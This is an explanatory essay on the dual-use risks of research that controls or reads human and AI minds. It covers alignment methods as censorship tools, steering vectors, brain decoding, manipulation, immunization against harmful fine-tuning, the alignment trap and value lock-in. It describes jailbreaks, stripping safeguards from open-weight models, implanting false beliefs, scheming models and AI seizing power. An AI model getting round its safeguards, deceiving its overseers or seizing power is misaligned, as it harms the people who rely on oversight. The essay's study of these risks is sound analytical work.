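# Dual-use risks of research on controlling or influencing the minds of humans and AI systems

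## What dual use means when the subject is a mind

Dual-use research produces results that people can use for both good and harm, whatever the researchers intended. Work on controlling what an AI model will say is a clear example. A company can train a chatbot to refuse when a user asks how to build a bomb. The same training, with a different list of forbidden questions, produces a chatbot that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) makes this comparison about alignment, the work of making an AI system act on intended goals and values.

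The concern covers research on human minds as well as chatbots. Neuroscientists infer words and intentions from brain activity and stimulate brains to alter mood or memory. Other researchers measure how far a conversation with an AI system can shift a person's beliefs. This work can restore speech to paralysed patients or expose a deceptive AI system, but it would also interest censors and interrogators. Some researchers fear that it could lead to value lock-in, a state in which one set of values is dominant and nobody can change it.

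"Mind" is a loose term here. Whether a language model experiences anything makes little difference to its potential for misuse, because someone else can read or alter the information and dispositions it holds either way.

### Two senses of dual use

The term "dual use" came from arms control, where it meant technology with both civilian and military applications. *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation* (2026) traces it as far back as 1993, in a discussion of weapons of mass destruction. *Limits of Dual Use*, a reply in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, dates a second meaning to 2001, when researchers in Australia accidentally created a lethal poxvirus. People then also began using the term for research with both benign and harmful applications, military or not.

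For minds, the later meaning of dual use fits better because many of the troubling uses are not military. *Harmful uses of patentable neurotechnology* (2024) describes a civilian case in which a delivery company gives its drivers headsets that record brain activity through the scalp. The recordings could reveal a drowsy driver in time to prevent a crash, but they could also help the company discourage breaks and reward overwork.

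In *The Limits of Dual Use*, Mahfoud, Aicardi and colleagues (2018) argue that academic and military brain research have become so entangled that the binary label "dual use" often obscures which uses are objectionable. They argue that regulators should instead name harmful uses in politics, security, intelligence and the military. Ball and Hackemann offer a test of this more specific kind for AI, counting an application as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor contest the decision.

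In all these versions, the two uses belong to the tool itself. Charlie Steiner's *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023) instead defines dual use by a technology's place in a "tech tree", a diagram in which each technology unlocks others further along. The tree ends in several versions of superintelligent AI, some good for humanity and some bad. A technology is good if having it for free would improve the chance of reaching a good version first, given what everyone else is doing, and bad if it would reduce that chance. Dual-use research is an important prerequisite of both good and bad later technologies. Whether research is dual-use therefore depends on the rest of the field, and can change over time even if the tool stays the same.

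Research can be dual use in one sense but not the other, as a drug-design experiment shows. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026) describes how a group took an AI model that designs medicines and reversed its scoring, so that it rewarded predicted toxicity instead of penalising it. In under six hours the model generated tens of thousands of candidate poisons, including known chemical-warfare agents. Nobody synthesised any of them. Steiner cites this case as dual use in the ordinary sense, and it plainly is. It is very probably not dual use in the tech-tree sense, since neither safe nor unsafe superintelligent AI depends on a better generator of drug molecules. The reverse is also possible. Making a model cope with unusual inputs looks harmless on its own, but Steiner treats it as a possible step towards both a safe system and a more capable unsafe one.

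Steiner's tree concerns superintelligent AI, but the idea of a prerequisite also applies to controlling minds. A technique for locating a belief inside a model might be useless to today's censors but necessary for much more capable ones.

### What a developer can control in a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, a short piece at a time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a model learns from examples rather than following rules written by its developers. Data pass through layers of simple processing units that loosely resemble neurons, and each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. When the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights. Roughly speaking, the weights hold what the model has learned, and they stay fixed after training until somebody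 trains the model again. Activations are the numbers the model computes using those weights while it processes a particular input, so they differ with every sentence.

A developer who wanted to keep the Tiananmen massacre out of a model's answers could intervene at three points.

The earliest place to intervene is the training data. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model processes a collection of text, much of it from the internet. Developers already filter this collection to remove duplicates, private data and dangerous material. Crude filters count forbidden words or block listed websites, while finer ones use a trained classifier to recognise a topic or viewpoint. A model whose training data contains no account of the massacre cannot describe it unless someone supplies the facts in later training or in the conversation.

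Post-training comes next and shapes how the model answers. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the main model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Whoever selects and briefs the raters strongly influences the result. Other methods replace the raters with written principles. Post-training may teach the model to decline questions about the massacre while leaving the facts in its weights, and further training or a cleverly worded request can sometimes bring them out. Steiner calls RLHF "the poster child" of alignment research that other people also want to use.

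The last point for intervention is run time, when people are already using the model and a developer can influence its output without changing its weights. The developer can give the model a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message and usually hidden from the user. A separate filter can also check the question before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user.

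Ball and Hackemann compare what each point of control demands and how deep it goes:

| | Filtering training data | Post-training | Run-time instructions and filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | pre-training process | model weights | running system |
| Computing power | very high | moderate to high | negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | high | moderate to high | low to moderate |
| Ease of change | moderate to difficult | moderate | easy |
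| Depth of change | fundamental | persistent | superficial |

A would-be censor faces a trade-off. Almost anyone who runs a chatbot can rewrite its system prompt in minutes, but only a well-resourced actor that trains its own models can keep a model from learning something in the first place.

### What a brain recording contains

A brain recording measures the electrical activity of neurons, or the magnetic and metabolic changes that go with it. Tennison and Moreno (2012), in *Neuroscience, Ethics, and National Security*, relay a warning from the US National Research Council that neurological measurements do not directly reveal psychological states. Brain decoding, which infers words, images or intentions from recorded activity, therefore needs an intermediate step. Researchers usually train software on recordings for which they already know what the person was hearing, seeing or trying to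 do.

The main methods of recording brain activity differ in how much they detect and how burdensome they are, as *Brain-computer interface* (Jain, Raveendran and colleagues, 2026) explains for clinicians. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp. It is cheap and portable and tracks rapid changes, but it can locate a signal only to within a few centimetres, and eye movements contaminate the recording. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen using a large, expensive scanner. It locates activity better than EEG and needs no surgery, but the response peaks three to six seconds after the neurons fire. A person speaking at an ordinary rate of 120 to 150 words a minute says six to fifteen words in that time.

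Electrodes implanted in the brain can detect a single neuron firing. Jain and colleagues put the signal-to-noise ratio of implanted sensors at about 100 times that of scalp recordings. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication* (2025) reports that patients with such implants can communicate at about 62 words a minute, around half the speed of natural speech.

People have some protection against misuse of brain recording, because the most detailed recordings require surgery and the headset that an employer could most easily impose on a workforce records the least detail. Language models lack this protection, since a developer who holds the weights can record every activation exactly, run the same input a thousand times, and restore the original model after altering it.

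### Reading a mind and changing it

The driver's headset only reads brain activity, whereas transcranial magnetic stimulation changes it with magnetic pulses from outside the skull. Tennison and Moreno found that the US military was interested in both. EEG might show whether a suspect recognises something he claims not to know, and magnetic stimulation might enhance or suppress particular brain functions in soldiers. Reading brain activity can expose what people know or think, as in an interrogation or a loyalty test, even if it leaves their beliefs unchanged. The danger of stimulation is that it could alter those beliefs.

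Some tools can both read a mind and change it. Implanted electrodes can stimulate the brain as well as record from it, and *Brain–Computer Interfaces in Parkinson's Disease Rehabilitation* (2025) gives the example of deep brain stimulation for movement disorders. In a language model, the step from reading to changing can require only arithmetic. Researchers give the model some prompts that bring out a trait and some that do not, then use the difference in its activations to extract a vector, a list of numbers that represents the trait. *VSPO* (2026) notes that researchers have used such vectors both to monitor a model's traits and to intervene on them.

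*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) applies the technique to a model playing economic games, such as one in which a player decides how much money to share. To read the trait, the researchers multiply the activations at one layer of the network, *a*, by the trait vector, *x*, entry by entry and add up the results, which gives a score, *a* · *x*. To change the model's behaviour, they use steering, which means adding β*x* to *a* while the model is writing. A positive β pushes the model towards the trait, and a negative β pushes it away. A probe, by contrast, is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property such as truth or deception from activations without changing them.

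### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Most influence on human minds needs no equipment. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define persuasion as offering someone reasons to think about and evaluate, and coercion as constraining a person's options until the only rational choice is the one the coercer wants. Kiener, in *Coercion*, defines coercion more narrowly, as the use of force or threats to control what a person does. Targets of persuasion or coercion usually know they are being influenced. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Their example is someone who wants a partner to clean the house and falsely says that the partner's mother is coming to visit.

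Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) takes a case from the medical ethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in which a doctor wants a patient to take a necessary drug. Explaining why would be persuasion, and forcing the patient would be coercion. Instead, the doctor makes it clear that being refused would be upsetting, and the patient, intimidated but unconvinced, gives in. Faden, Beauchamp and King call this manipulation, though the patient can see what the doctor is doing. Philosophers have not settled on a definition, but a serviceable one is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, often without their knowledge.

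*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing a belief or behaviour, and "manipulation" for the harmful kind, which deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. An experiment on persuasion in this broad sense may have measured the effect of good arguments, manipulation or both, and readers cannot tell which from the size of the change in opinion.

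These categories partly apply to machines too. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) extends them to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. One agent can coerce another by threatening its access to tools or its performance score, and the definition does not require that the target can suffer. But anyone who holds a model's weights can change it directly, without arguing with it or threatening it. Philosophers debating free will discuss what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls global manipulation, the reprogramming of all or most of someone's mental states, typically by neural engineering or supernatural intervention. This remains largely a thought experiment for people, but developers do something close to it whenever they retrain a language model.

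### What different kinds of evidence can show

A sign that helps people detect a behaviour does not necessarily help them produce it. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) gives an example from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In a balanced set of 300 responses, the model's reasoning stopped as soon as it started in 96% of the refusals. But when the researchers forced the reasoning to stop early on 100 requests, the model refused only three.

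Researchers can easily test what causes a model's behavior by altering one thing and running the model again, but a result from one model may not hold in the next. With people, they can use random assignment. If they randomly choose who talks to a persuasive chatbot, a difference in opinion afterwards is good evidence that the chatbot caused it. It is weak evidence about what those people will believe a year later, unless researchers ask them again then. Brain studies often involve a handful of cooperative volunteers, so the results may not apply to a suspect who is trying to hide something.

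Records of what states and companies have done can establish that someone tried a method on real people, and sometimes why, but they seldom include a comparison group to show whether it worked. Tests of chatbots already in use show what a model will not discuss. From outside, though, a refusal that comes from post-training can look the same as one that comes from a filter, and neither proves what the developer intended. Theoretical arguments can cover regimes and technologies that do not exist yet, but they rest on premises about who will have these methods and what those people will want, and experiments can test only some of those premises.

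## The argument that a method of control serves whoever holds it

The same training can stop a chatbot from discussing bombs or Tiananmen, depending on the list of forbidden questions. Several writers have generalised from cases like this to every technique for controlling a mind:

1. A method of control takes a target as an input, such as the answers a model should prefer or the belief a person should end up with.
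2. The method does not choose the target. Whoever uses the method does.
3. A better method therefore makes everyone who holds it more effective, whatever they want.

Ball and Hackemann call alignment methods "purpose-agnostic tools". They find the same gap in a common definition of alignment as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. That definition covers a dictator's intentions, since they are human intentions too.

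Even if the argument is sound, research on control might do more good than harm. That depends on who ends up holding the method, what would happen if nobody had it, and whether it works as well for bad targets as for good ones.

### Whether a method leaves its target open

The main ways of shaping a language model take a target as an input. In RLHF the target is the raters' preferences, and in steering it is a trait and a direction.

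The claim that a method does not determine its own target has a more ambitious form, based on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a technique able to point a very powerful AI at the flourishing of all sapient life could point it at anything else. The post measures goals by the information needed to describe them. By its reasoning, describing a perfect world to a machine would take many thousands of bits, and describing a hell would take about as many because it is the same description with the sign flipped, so anyone with tools good enough to build the first could also build the second.

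The same reasoning is somewhat reassuring, because it implies that an accidental hell is very unlikely. A developer with cruder tools would end up with an AI whose goals were close to random, and according to the post, such an AI would probably kill everyone quickly.

A commenter objected that the argument assumes developers specify an AI's goals from scratch. Language models learn from human writing and may absorb human values along with the language. If developers trained every general AI system this way, it might be impossible to aim one at an arbitrary goal. The post's author replied that even the essay that introduced this possibility, known as "alignment by default", gave it only about a 10% chance.

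The objection is stronger against extreme goals than against everyday misuse. A censor does not need a model with inhuman values. Plenty of human writing defends censorship, and a model can learn to avoid one topic while staying polite and useful on all others.

### From propaganda to safety research

An early version of the worry concerned the use of AI to control people. In *Ideological engineering and social control*, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2017) asked whether government control of behaviour and ideology would become one of AI's biggest medium-term risks. He cited a Chinese government plan from that summer that sought a decisive lead in AI by 2030 and proposed using AI for "social governance".

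Miller's most specific example was inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that infers what people want from what they do. Alignment researchers study it as a way to teach AI systems human preferences. Miller saw that a propaganda office could use it to model a whole population, then test slogans and justifications on the model before releasing them. He thought the AI could be far below human level. It also would not have to be very reliable because, unlike with a self-driving car crash, the public might never learn that a secret system had flagged the wrong people as dissidents.

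One reader doubted that the balance of power would change, since activists and small publishers could use the same tools. This is also a fair objection to the general argument, because if everyone's messages become equally more persuasive, no one gains an advantage over the others. Miller's case therefore depends on governments having some further advantage. He suggested that they would build such systems quickly and secretly, before dissidents could work out a response.

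Another commenter extended the worry to nearly all research on persuasion, marketing and advocacy, arguing that any study of how to change minds makes mind control a little more likely. The commenter still planned to do such research on behalf of animals, because people who pay attention to evidence would be the most likely to use the findings, and because a study of how to make people more empathetic would be more useful to animal advocates than to the meat industry. The commenter admitted that both reasons were fragile. The second at least identifies a real difference between findings, since one about empathy favours some causes over others, while one about how often to repeat a slogan would help any cause.

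Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, applied the argument to safety research. He holds that the safety of any technical advance depends on the society that uses it. If a user wants to build an unsafe AI, an obedient AI will help, and a truthful one will answer the user's questions truthfully. Tools for understanding a model's internal workings help developers build the next model faster. Companies also put any new way of making AI do what they want into products almost immediately, which speeds up the whole field. Critch concludes that researchers need an explicit picture of who will use their work and for what, though he offers no method for forming one.

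A reader of Critch's argument accepted the examples but thought research on obedience could still be a good bet. If an AI that nobody can direct is much more likely to cause disaster than one that obeys the wrong people, then work on obedience reduces the total danger, even if the researcher doesn't know who will use it. Critch's examples show that obedience can do harm, but not how often it would.

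Another reader proposed an exception for work that reveals danger, such as BadLlama, which showed that people could strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama models. Someone else answered that BadLlama did good because its results were public, and that a company that kept the same knowledge to itself could use it to remove safeguards.

### Developers, governments and users

People differ greatly in how far they can use these methods, and someone typing into a chatbot can hardly use them at all. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) measured how much prompting could change language models' choices in 20 decisions, each with one option that fitted the models' alignment training and one that did not. A version of Llama without post-training preferred the aligned option in ten of the 20, no more often than chance. Post-training switched its preference to the aligned option in nine of the other ten.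 The study also paired scenarios with prompts that might reverse the choice. In 59 of 60 such pairs, Anthropic's model Claude never picked the other option in 50 attempts.

Better post-training therefore strengthens the developer's position against the user's. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that post-training can even amount to indirect coercion, because limiting what people can do with a tool subjects them to standards they do not share. It compares this to an abusive partner controlling someone's bank account. The comparison fits less well when users have alternatives. A user who dislikes one chatbot's rules can often switch to another, whereas the partner's victim may have no other money.

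Governments can remove those alternatives. Ball and Hackemann note that states seldom build leading models themselves but can require companies to align models with official views and ban models that don't comply. A state can also censor without alignment methods by banning foreign chatbots, as China has done. This weakens the case for blaming the research, since some censorship would happen anyway. The case still has some force, because a ban leaves citizens with no chatbot, while an aligned model gives them a helpful one that also censors.

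Users keep some power as long as control is imperfect. Ball and Hackemann describe, but do not share, the view that jailbreaks are a safeguard for freedom. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's restrictions, much as a virtual private network gets round a national firewall. On this view, every improvement in a model's robustness would deprive people in repressive states of a way to escape control. Ball and Hackemann oppose halting alignment research, partly because criminals use jailbreaks too. They also cite reports of suicides linked to badly aligned chatbots.

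### Whether control can work in only one direction

Who holds a method of control matters more if the method can also serve bad ends. *Control Symmetry*, a post written to motivate a project at the 2024 AI Safety Camp, a programme for small research teams, introduced the term "control symmetry" for the degree to which a method works equally well towards an end and its opposite. The post was prompted by a paper on steering whose technique could make a model more power-seeking as readily as less.

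The project's proposal, *Asymmetric control in LLMs*, found symmetry in how researchers measure success. Model editing aims to change single facts stored in a model's weights, for instance to correct an error, but its main benchmark, Counterfact, scores an edit by how well it makes the model assert something false.

The proposal, led by Domenic Rosati of Dalhousie University, called the search for a one-way method a "moonshot" and said the team was not convinced that such a method could exist. One simple idea was to show a model examples of bad steering during training so that it learned to resist them. Rosati expected this to fail in situations the examples didn't cover. He argued that failure would still be informative, because it would give researchers reason to be much more careful about developing control techniques at all.

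*Control Symmetry* suggests that factual accuracy may be a natural exception. True statements fit together because they describe the same world. A model that asserts a falsehood has to reconcile it with everything else it has learned, and the resulting inconsistencies could damage its general abilities. Correcting a model's errors would not cause this problem. The post's evidence is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model consults documents before it answers. The example is doubtful because whoever runs the model also chooses the documents.

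Experiments on implanting beliefs give the idea partial support. Training can make a model believe many false claims, though both *Believe It or Not* (2025) and *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) report trouble with the most egregious ones. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a model on wrong answers. Contrary to the post's prediction, the model's general abilities barely suffered, but it began to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, and more often the more strongly it had disbelieved what it was taught. The rate passed 60% with the most wrong answers in mathematics. The effect was weaker for 11 of 12 false claims when the training data described a coherent world in which the claim was true. Teaching a model falsehoods can therefore damage it, but a propagandist can reduce the damage by telling a consistent story.

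A commenter on *Control Symmetry* expected control techniques to favor good uses slightly at most. If goals and intelligence are independent, a technique for making an AI kind to humans should also be able to make it kind to man-eating tigers. The commenter could think of two slight advantages for good uses. A model might find the moral case for being a good assistant more convincing than the case for running war machines well. And most people whose writing ends up in training data are reasonably decent, so a model may start out closer to decency than to villainy. A developer with time and money could still overcome both advantages.

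Rosati went on to study a more limited kind of one-way control. Once a developer has released a model's weights, other people can retrain it on harmful examples and undo its safety training. Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, set out what a defence against this would have to achieve. Call the defended model *M*\*, the set of harmful examples *D*, and the measured harmfulness of the model's output *f*. The defender sets φ, the most harm they will accept. The model has strong resistance if, after any number of training steps *t*,

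*f*(*M*\*ₜ, *D*) ≤ φ

Weak resistance requires only that crossing the threshold φ take more training than the attacker can carry out. The defence should also leave the model's other abilities intact and work against harmful examples the defender has never seen. Ideally, the model should still be able to learn harmless tasks.

The formula does not define harm. The defender chooses *D*, *f* and φ, and Rosati and colleagues state that the defender decides what counts as harm. They acknowledge that this choice may favour some groups over others. A government could put accounts of the Tiananmen massacre into *D*, and a successful defence would then stop its citizens from teaching the model what happened. This kind of control works in one direction, but the defender chooses that direction, so it can protect a censor's work as well as a safety team's.

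The point is partly theoretical for now. *Representation Noising* (2024) presented a defence designed to meet all of these conditions, but in 2026 Bengio and colleagues still judged that safeguards were much easier to remove from models with public weights than from closed models.

### Safety research as a path to power

An argument known as the alignment trap starts from the weaknesses of past dictatorships. Stalin could never be sure what his subordinates thought. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, relied on informers who made mistakes and sometimes changed sides. Soviet planners could not process information fast enough to run an economy. Perfectly aligned AI systems would be loyal, tireless officials, and a ruler who had them would no longer depend on people who might hesitate or refuse. The argument extends Miller's worry about control over the population to control over the regime's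 own staff. If it is right, each success in making AI safer brings such control closer, partly by attracting investment.

The most serious reply is that someone or something will hold the power anyway. If researchers don't find ways to control AI, powerful systems may still be built, and they would hold whatever power they gained. Much of the alignment trap would still apply. For example, copies of an uncontrolled AI could coordinate at least as smoothly as a dictator's loyal machines. The critic who made this point thought humans using AI to seize power was probably less bad than AI seizing it for itself, depending on the humans and the AI.

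*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) supports part of this reply. It agrees that AI can strengthen a government's control at the people's expense, but argues that everyone can also lose control at once, so one side's loss is not always another's gain. For example, three companies accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, so a failure in their systems could affect many firms at the same time.

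The reply assumes that developers will build very powerful AI whether or not they can control it. The same critic thought they would, and cited the history of the field. But if the fear of losing control does hold some developers back, better methods of control would remove that restraint.

Another response separates kinds of safety work by how much they would help a would-be autocrat. Research can help directly, by giving the autocrat more useful AI. It can also reassure an autocrat who would otherwise hold off for fear that the AI would seize power first. Work that demonstrates the dangers of AI does neither, and may deter the autocrat. Alignment could do both. AI control, in the narrow sense safety researchers use for containing a model that may be working against its operators, falls in between. The respondent thought it gave an autocrat less direct help than alignment. He thought it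 might offer some reassurance, but expected most developers to go ahead without it unless they had obvious evidence of a model scheming against them. These are one person's judgements, but they undercut the claim that all safety research is equally dangerous.

Obedience to a user also differs from good values, because an obedient AI would help the user plan a coup and an AI with good values would refuse. The economics paper *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) draws a related distinction between direct and social goals for AI systems. An AI that served society's goals would be of little use to a tyrant.

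When an AI is trained to have good values, control of the method passes from the user to whoever decides which values count as good. Developers may also prefer an obedient AI. One respondent argued that almost any technique for instilling good values would work even better for making an AI follow instructions. The head of a major project could then keep correcting the system, and would have little reason to risk relying on its judgement. Another respondent saw no commercial or military incentive to align AI with the interests of most people.

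### The case for leaving AI unaligned

Andrew Sauer takes the argument furthest in *The case against AI alignment*, concluding that nobody should solve alignment. He accepts that an unaligned superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, but out of indifference. He thinks an AI aligned with human wishes would be worse because it would take an interest in people. He argues that nearly everyone has some group they would like to see suffer or whose suffering they would ignore. The human body limits how much suffering a torturer can inflict, but copying minds onto computers would remove that limit. He therefore prefers extinction to any future in which an AI serves human values.

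Sauer thinks the best objection to his argument is that an unaligned AI might create great numbers of suffering minds as working parts of its own machinery, in which case leaving it unaligned would not prevent the suffering. He gives two answers, both of which are guesses about the design of machines that do not exist. The first is that an AI with full control would have reason to eliminate such minds, because they would dislike its plans and resist them. The second is that if such minds were useful after all, an aligned AI would create them too.

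Sauer's view of human nature is a weaker point. He cites the atrocities of history and the sincerity with which people tell each other to burn in hell. Critics replied that extreme torture is very rare, and that only a small share of ordinary people have ever become sadists. A commenter on Sauer's side argued from apathy instead of hatred, saying that slaveowners abused the people they enslaved for their own ends while the rest of society did not care enough to stop them. This is more plausible, but apathy leads most naturally to exploitation and neglect, and Sauer needs something close to endless torture to show that extinction would be better.

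Some alignment researchers have proposed aiming an AI at coherent extrapolated volition, meaning what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Sauer expects people's hatreds to survive that process. One critic found it implausible that every set of values reached this way would endorse suffering on a vast scale. Nobody has carried out such an extrapolation, so neither view has been tested.

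Another critic observed that Sauer describes a political failure, in which the technical problem is solved but the wrong people use the solution. That is a reason to work on who will control AI as well as how to control it. *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* shares Sauer's view that some futures are worse than extinction, but rejects giving up. It proposes keeping the full potential of alignment quiet and leaving the decision to a small group of altruistic, philosophically minded people, probably drawn from the author's own online community. The author admits to feeling like a supervillain while proposing this. A commenter replied that the real task was to prevent any single moment of total control, no matter who would have held it.

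## How control over minds could make a regime or a set of values permanent

A moment of total control would be much worse if nobody could undo it. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill compares history to molten glass, which can take many shapes until it cools and sets. He uses the term value lock-in for an event that causes a single value system to persist for an extremely long time.

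*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman for the research organisation Forethought, gives a more exact definition. Global value lock-in happens at a particular time if powerful actors might have adopted many different values before then, but afterwards all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any others. It need not last for ever, but it should last for at least millions of years, so a dictatorship that survived for a thousand years would be far too short to count.

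The definition can include rulers who could change course but never will. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), considers such rulers among the central cases. He cares more about whether values last than whether any particular regime does. The liberal values in the US Constitution, for example, have survived in recognisable form since the eighteenth century.

### Which mechanisms depend on controlling minds

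Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and define it as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They argue that AGI would make extremely stable institutions feasible, but don't claim that anyone is likely to build such institutions.

Such an institution would have to preserve its founders' values. Written texts preserve values poorly, since nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they think of a new technology. A stored AI system, or a digital copy of a human brain if that became possible, could answer questions about cases the founders never imagined. If copies were kept in many places, the chance of random damage corrupting most of them would fall exponentially as their number grew.

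The institution would also need staff who kept acting on those values. Even loyal AI officials would have to keep learning about the world, and learning might shift their values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest resetting each system often to a tested state and running an unaltered copy of the original whenever a hard case arises. Supervisors could inspect a system's internal computations for signs of doubt. If some argument regularly made systems depart from the institution's values, the institution could prevent them from ever encountering it, even if that halted progress in philosophy.

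The argument that permanence is possible therefore depends heavily on methods for reading and changing artificial minds. The three authors think a fairly easy version of alignment would be enough, because a dominant institution could use slow, inefficient AI of roughly human ability and ban anything better.

Control over human minds is less essential. If loyal AI systems ran the army, the police and the power stations, a regime could survive whatever the rest of the population thought. A regime worried about opposition could also assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expected the price to fall.

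MacAskill describes regimes that would go further and shape what people want. A dictator who had designed his subjects to love him would not need to spy on them. A dictator like Stalin who could copy his own mind could fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. People might even alter their own minds to fix their beliefs, as a zealot would by making his faith immune to evidence. The table lists the main mechanisms and the control over minds that each one needs.

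| Mechanism | How values would persist | Control over minds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions run by AI | AI systems enforce a fixed constitution, and unaltered copies check them | precise control of artificial minds |
| Rulers who do not die | the same person, or digital copies, keeps power | none for longer life; exact copying for digital rulers |
| Designed successors | today's powerful choose what later generations want | control of artificial minds, perhaps also human ones |
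| Self-modification | people make their own convictions unshakeable | control of one's own mind |
| Technological maturity | no new inventions upset the existing order | none |
| World domination or unbreachable defences | no rival can conquer or replace the regime | none |

### Why regimes have fallen

Rulers have so far had to rely on people, who can deceive them, change their minds or die. *AGI and Lock-in* lists foreign intervention, ageing leaders, new technologies and internal rebellion among the past causes of instability. Foreign armies ended Hitler's intended thousand-year Reich after 12 years. Rebellions can succeed because the rebels can defeat a loyal army, or because the army and the ruler's other essential supporters join them or do nothing to stop them.

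The need for loyalty therefore limits what an autocrat can do. An order to fire on a crowd works only if soldiers obey it, and troops who stay in their barracks can bring down a government without joining the protest. In the alignment trap, loyal AI would remove this limit, but a way to identify disloyal human soldiers in advance would weaken it even without such AI.

Fear also makes it harder for a ruler to learn what people think. People who hide their opinions from their neighbours also hide them from the police, a habit known as preference falsification. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) lists it among scholars' explanations for why the Iranian revolution and the Soviet collapse were such a surprise. If almost everyone pretends to be loyal, neither the ruler nor the opposition knows how many people would join a revolt once it started.

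### A protest that depends on one person

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gave each member of a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must join in before that person does. His main example was a riot, but he meant the model to cover any yes-or-no choice whose costs and benefits depend on how many others make it. Joining a protest is safer in a large crowd, where the police are less likely to arrest any one person. If *r*(*t*) is the share of the crowd protesting at time *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, then

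*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

and the protest stops growing once *r*(*t* + 1) equals *r*(*t*).

Suppose each of 100 people will join a protest once a certain number of others are protesting, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts alone, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are protesting. Without the person with threshold 1, the first person still protests, but everyone else is waiting for at least two others, so nobody joins.

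In Granovetter's own version, a second person with threshold 2 replaces the missing person, which raises the average threshold only from 49.50 to 49.51. Newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in one case and a lone troublemaker in the other, although the two crowds are almost identical.

A ruler who understood this would look for the earliest doubters. Removing the person with threshold 60 would leave 60 protesters, while removing the person with threshold 1 would leave only one. Granovetter's substitution suggests that the ruler would not have to arrest anybody if he could make one early doubter slightly more cautious.

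That person is hard to find because, until the first protester appears, someone with threshold 1 behaves exactly like someone with threshold 99. Informers who watch behaviour cannot tell them apart, but a reliable test of private loyalty might. Even such a test would be imperfect, because a threshold reflects courage as well as opinion, and a timid opponent of the regime may have a higher threshold than a reckless moderate.

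The result also depends on the strong assumptions that everyone can see the whole crowd, nobody goes home, and each threshold belongs to exactly one person. If two people had a threshold of 1, removing one of them would change nothing. The model also assumes that thresholds are rigid, so a person with a threshold of 2 will never join if only one other person is protesting.

Macy and Evtushenko let people go home, and let them sometimes join too early or hold back too long. In their simulations, the probability that a person protests is

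*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*m*(*T* − *L*)))

where *T* is the person's threshold and *L* the current turnout, both as percentages, and a smaller *m* means more erratic behaviour. They set *m* so that people departed from their thresholds about 3% of the time, and drew groups of 100 from a population with an average threshold of 25. With rigid thresholds, only a quarter of the protests reached nearly everyone. With a little randomness all of them did, within about 25 rounds. Groups of 1,000 needed only about ten rounds, because with more people there is more chance that somebody will step out early and bridge a gap. In groups of ten, the outcome stayed hard to predict.

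Hunting for individual doubters therefore looks futile in a large population that already wants change, but more promising in a small group such as a junta or a cabinet. With a whole population, a ruler would do better to use propaganda to lower everyone's enthusiasm for change. But neither paper tested its model on real protests.

Rulers can also suppress protest without knowing what anyone thinks. In the model, people join a protest because they see others joining, so a curfew or a telephone blackout could stop a cascade. Purges suppress protest by force. MacAskill cites Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. Stalin's Great Terror killed around a million people between 1936 and 1938.

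Mind-reading would make such repression more precise. That could still matter a good deal, because a regime that punished only its real opponents would lose fewer useful subordinates and give fewer loyal people a reason to turn against it.

### How long a regime would last

As an illustration, suppose a hypothetical regime has the same chance *p* of falling every year. It will last 1/*p* years on average, and its chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

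| Yearly chance of falling | Expected duration | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 0.6% | practically zero |
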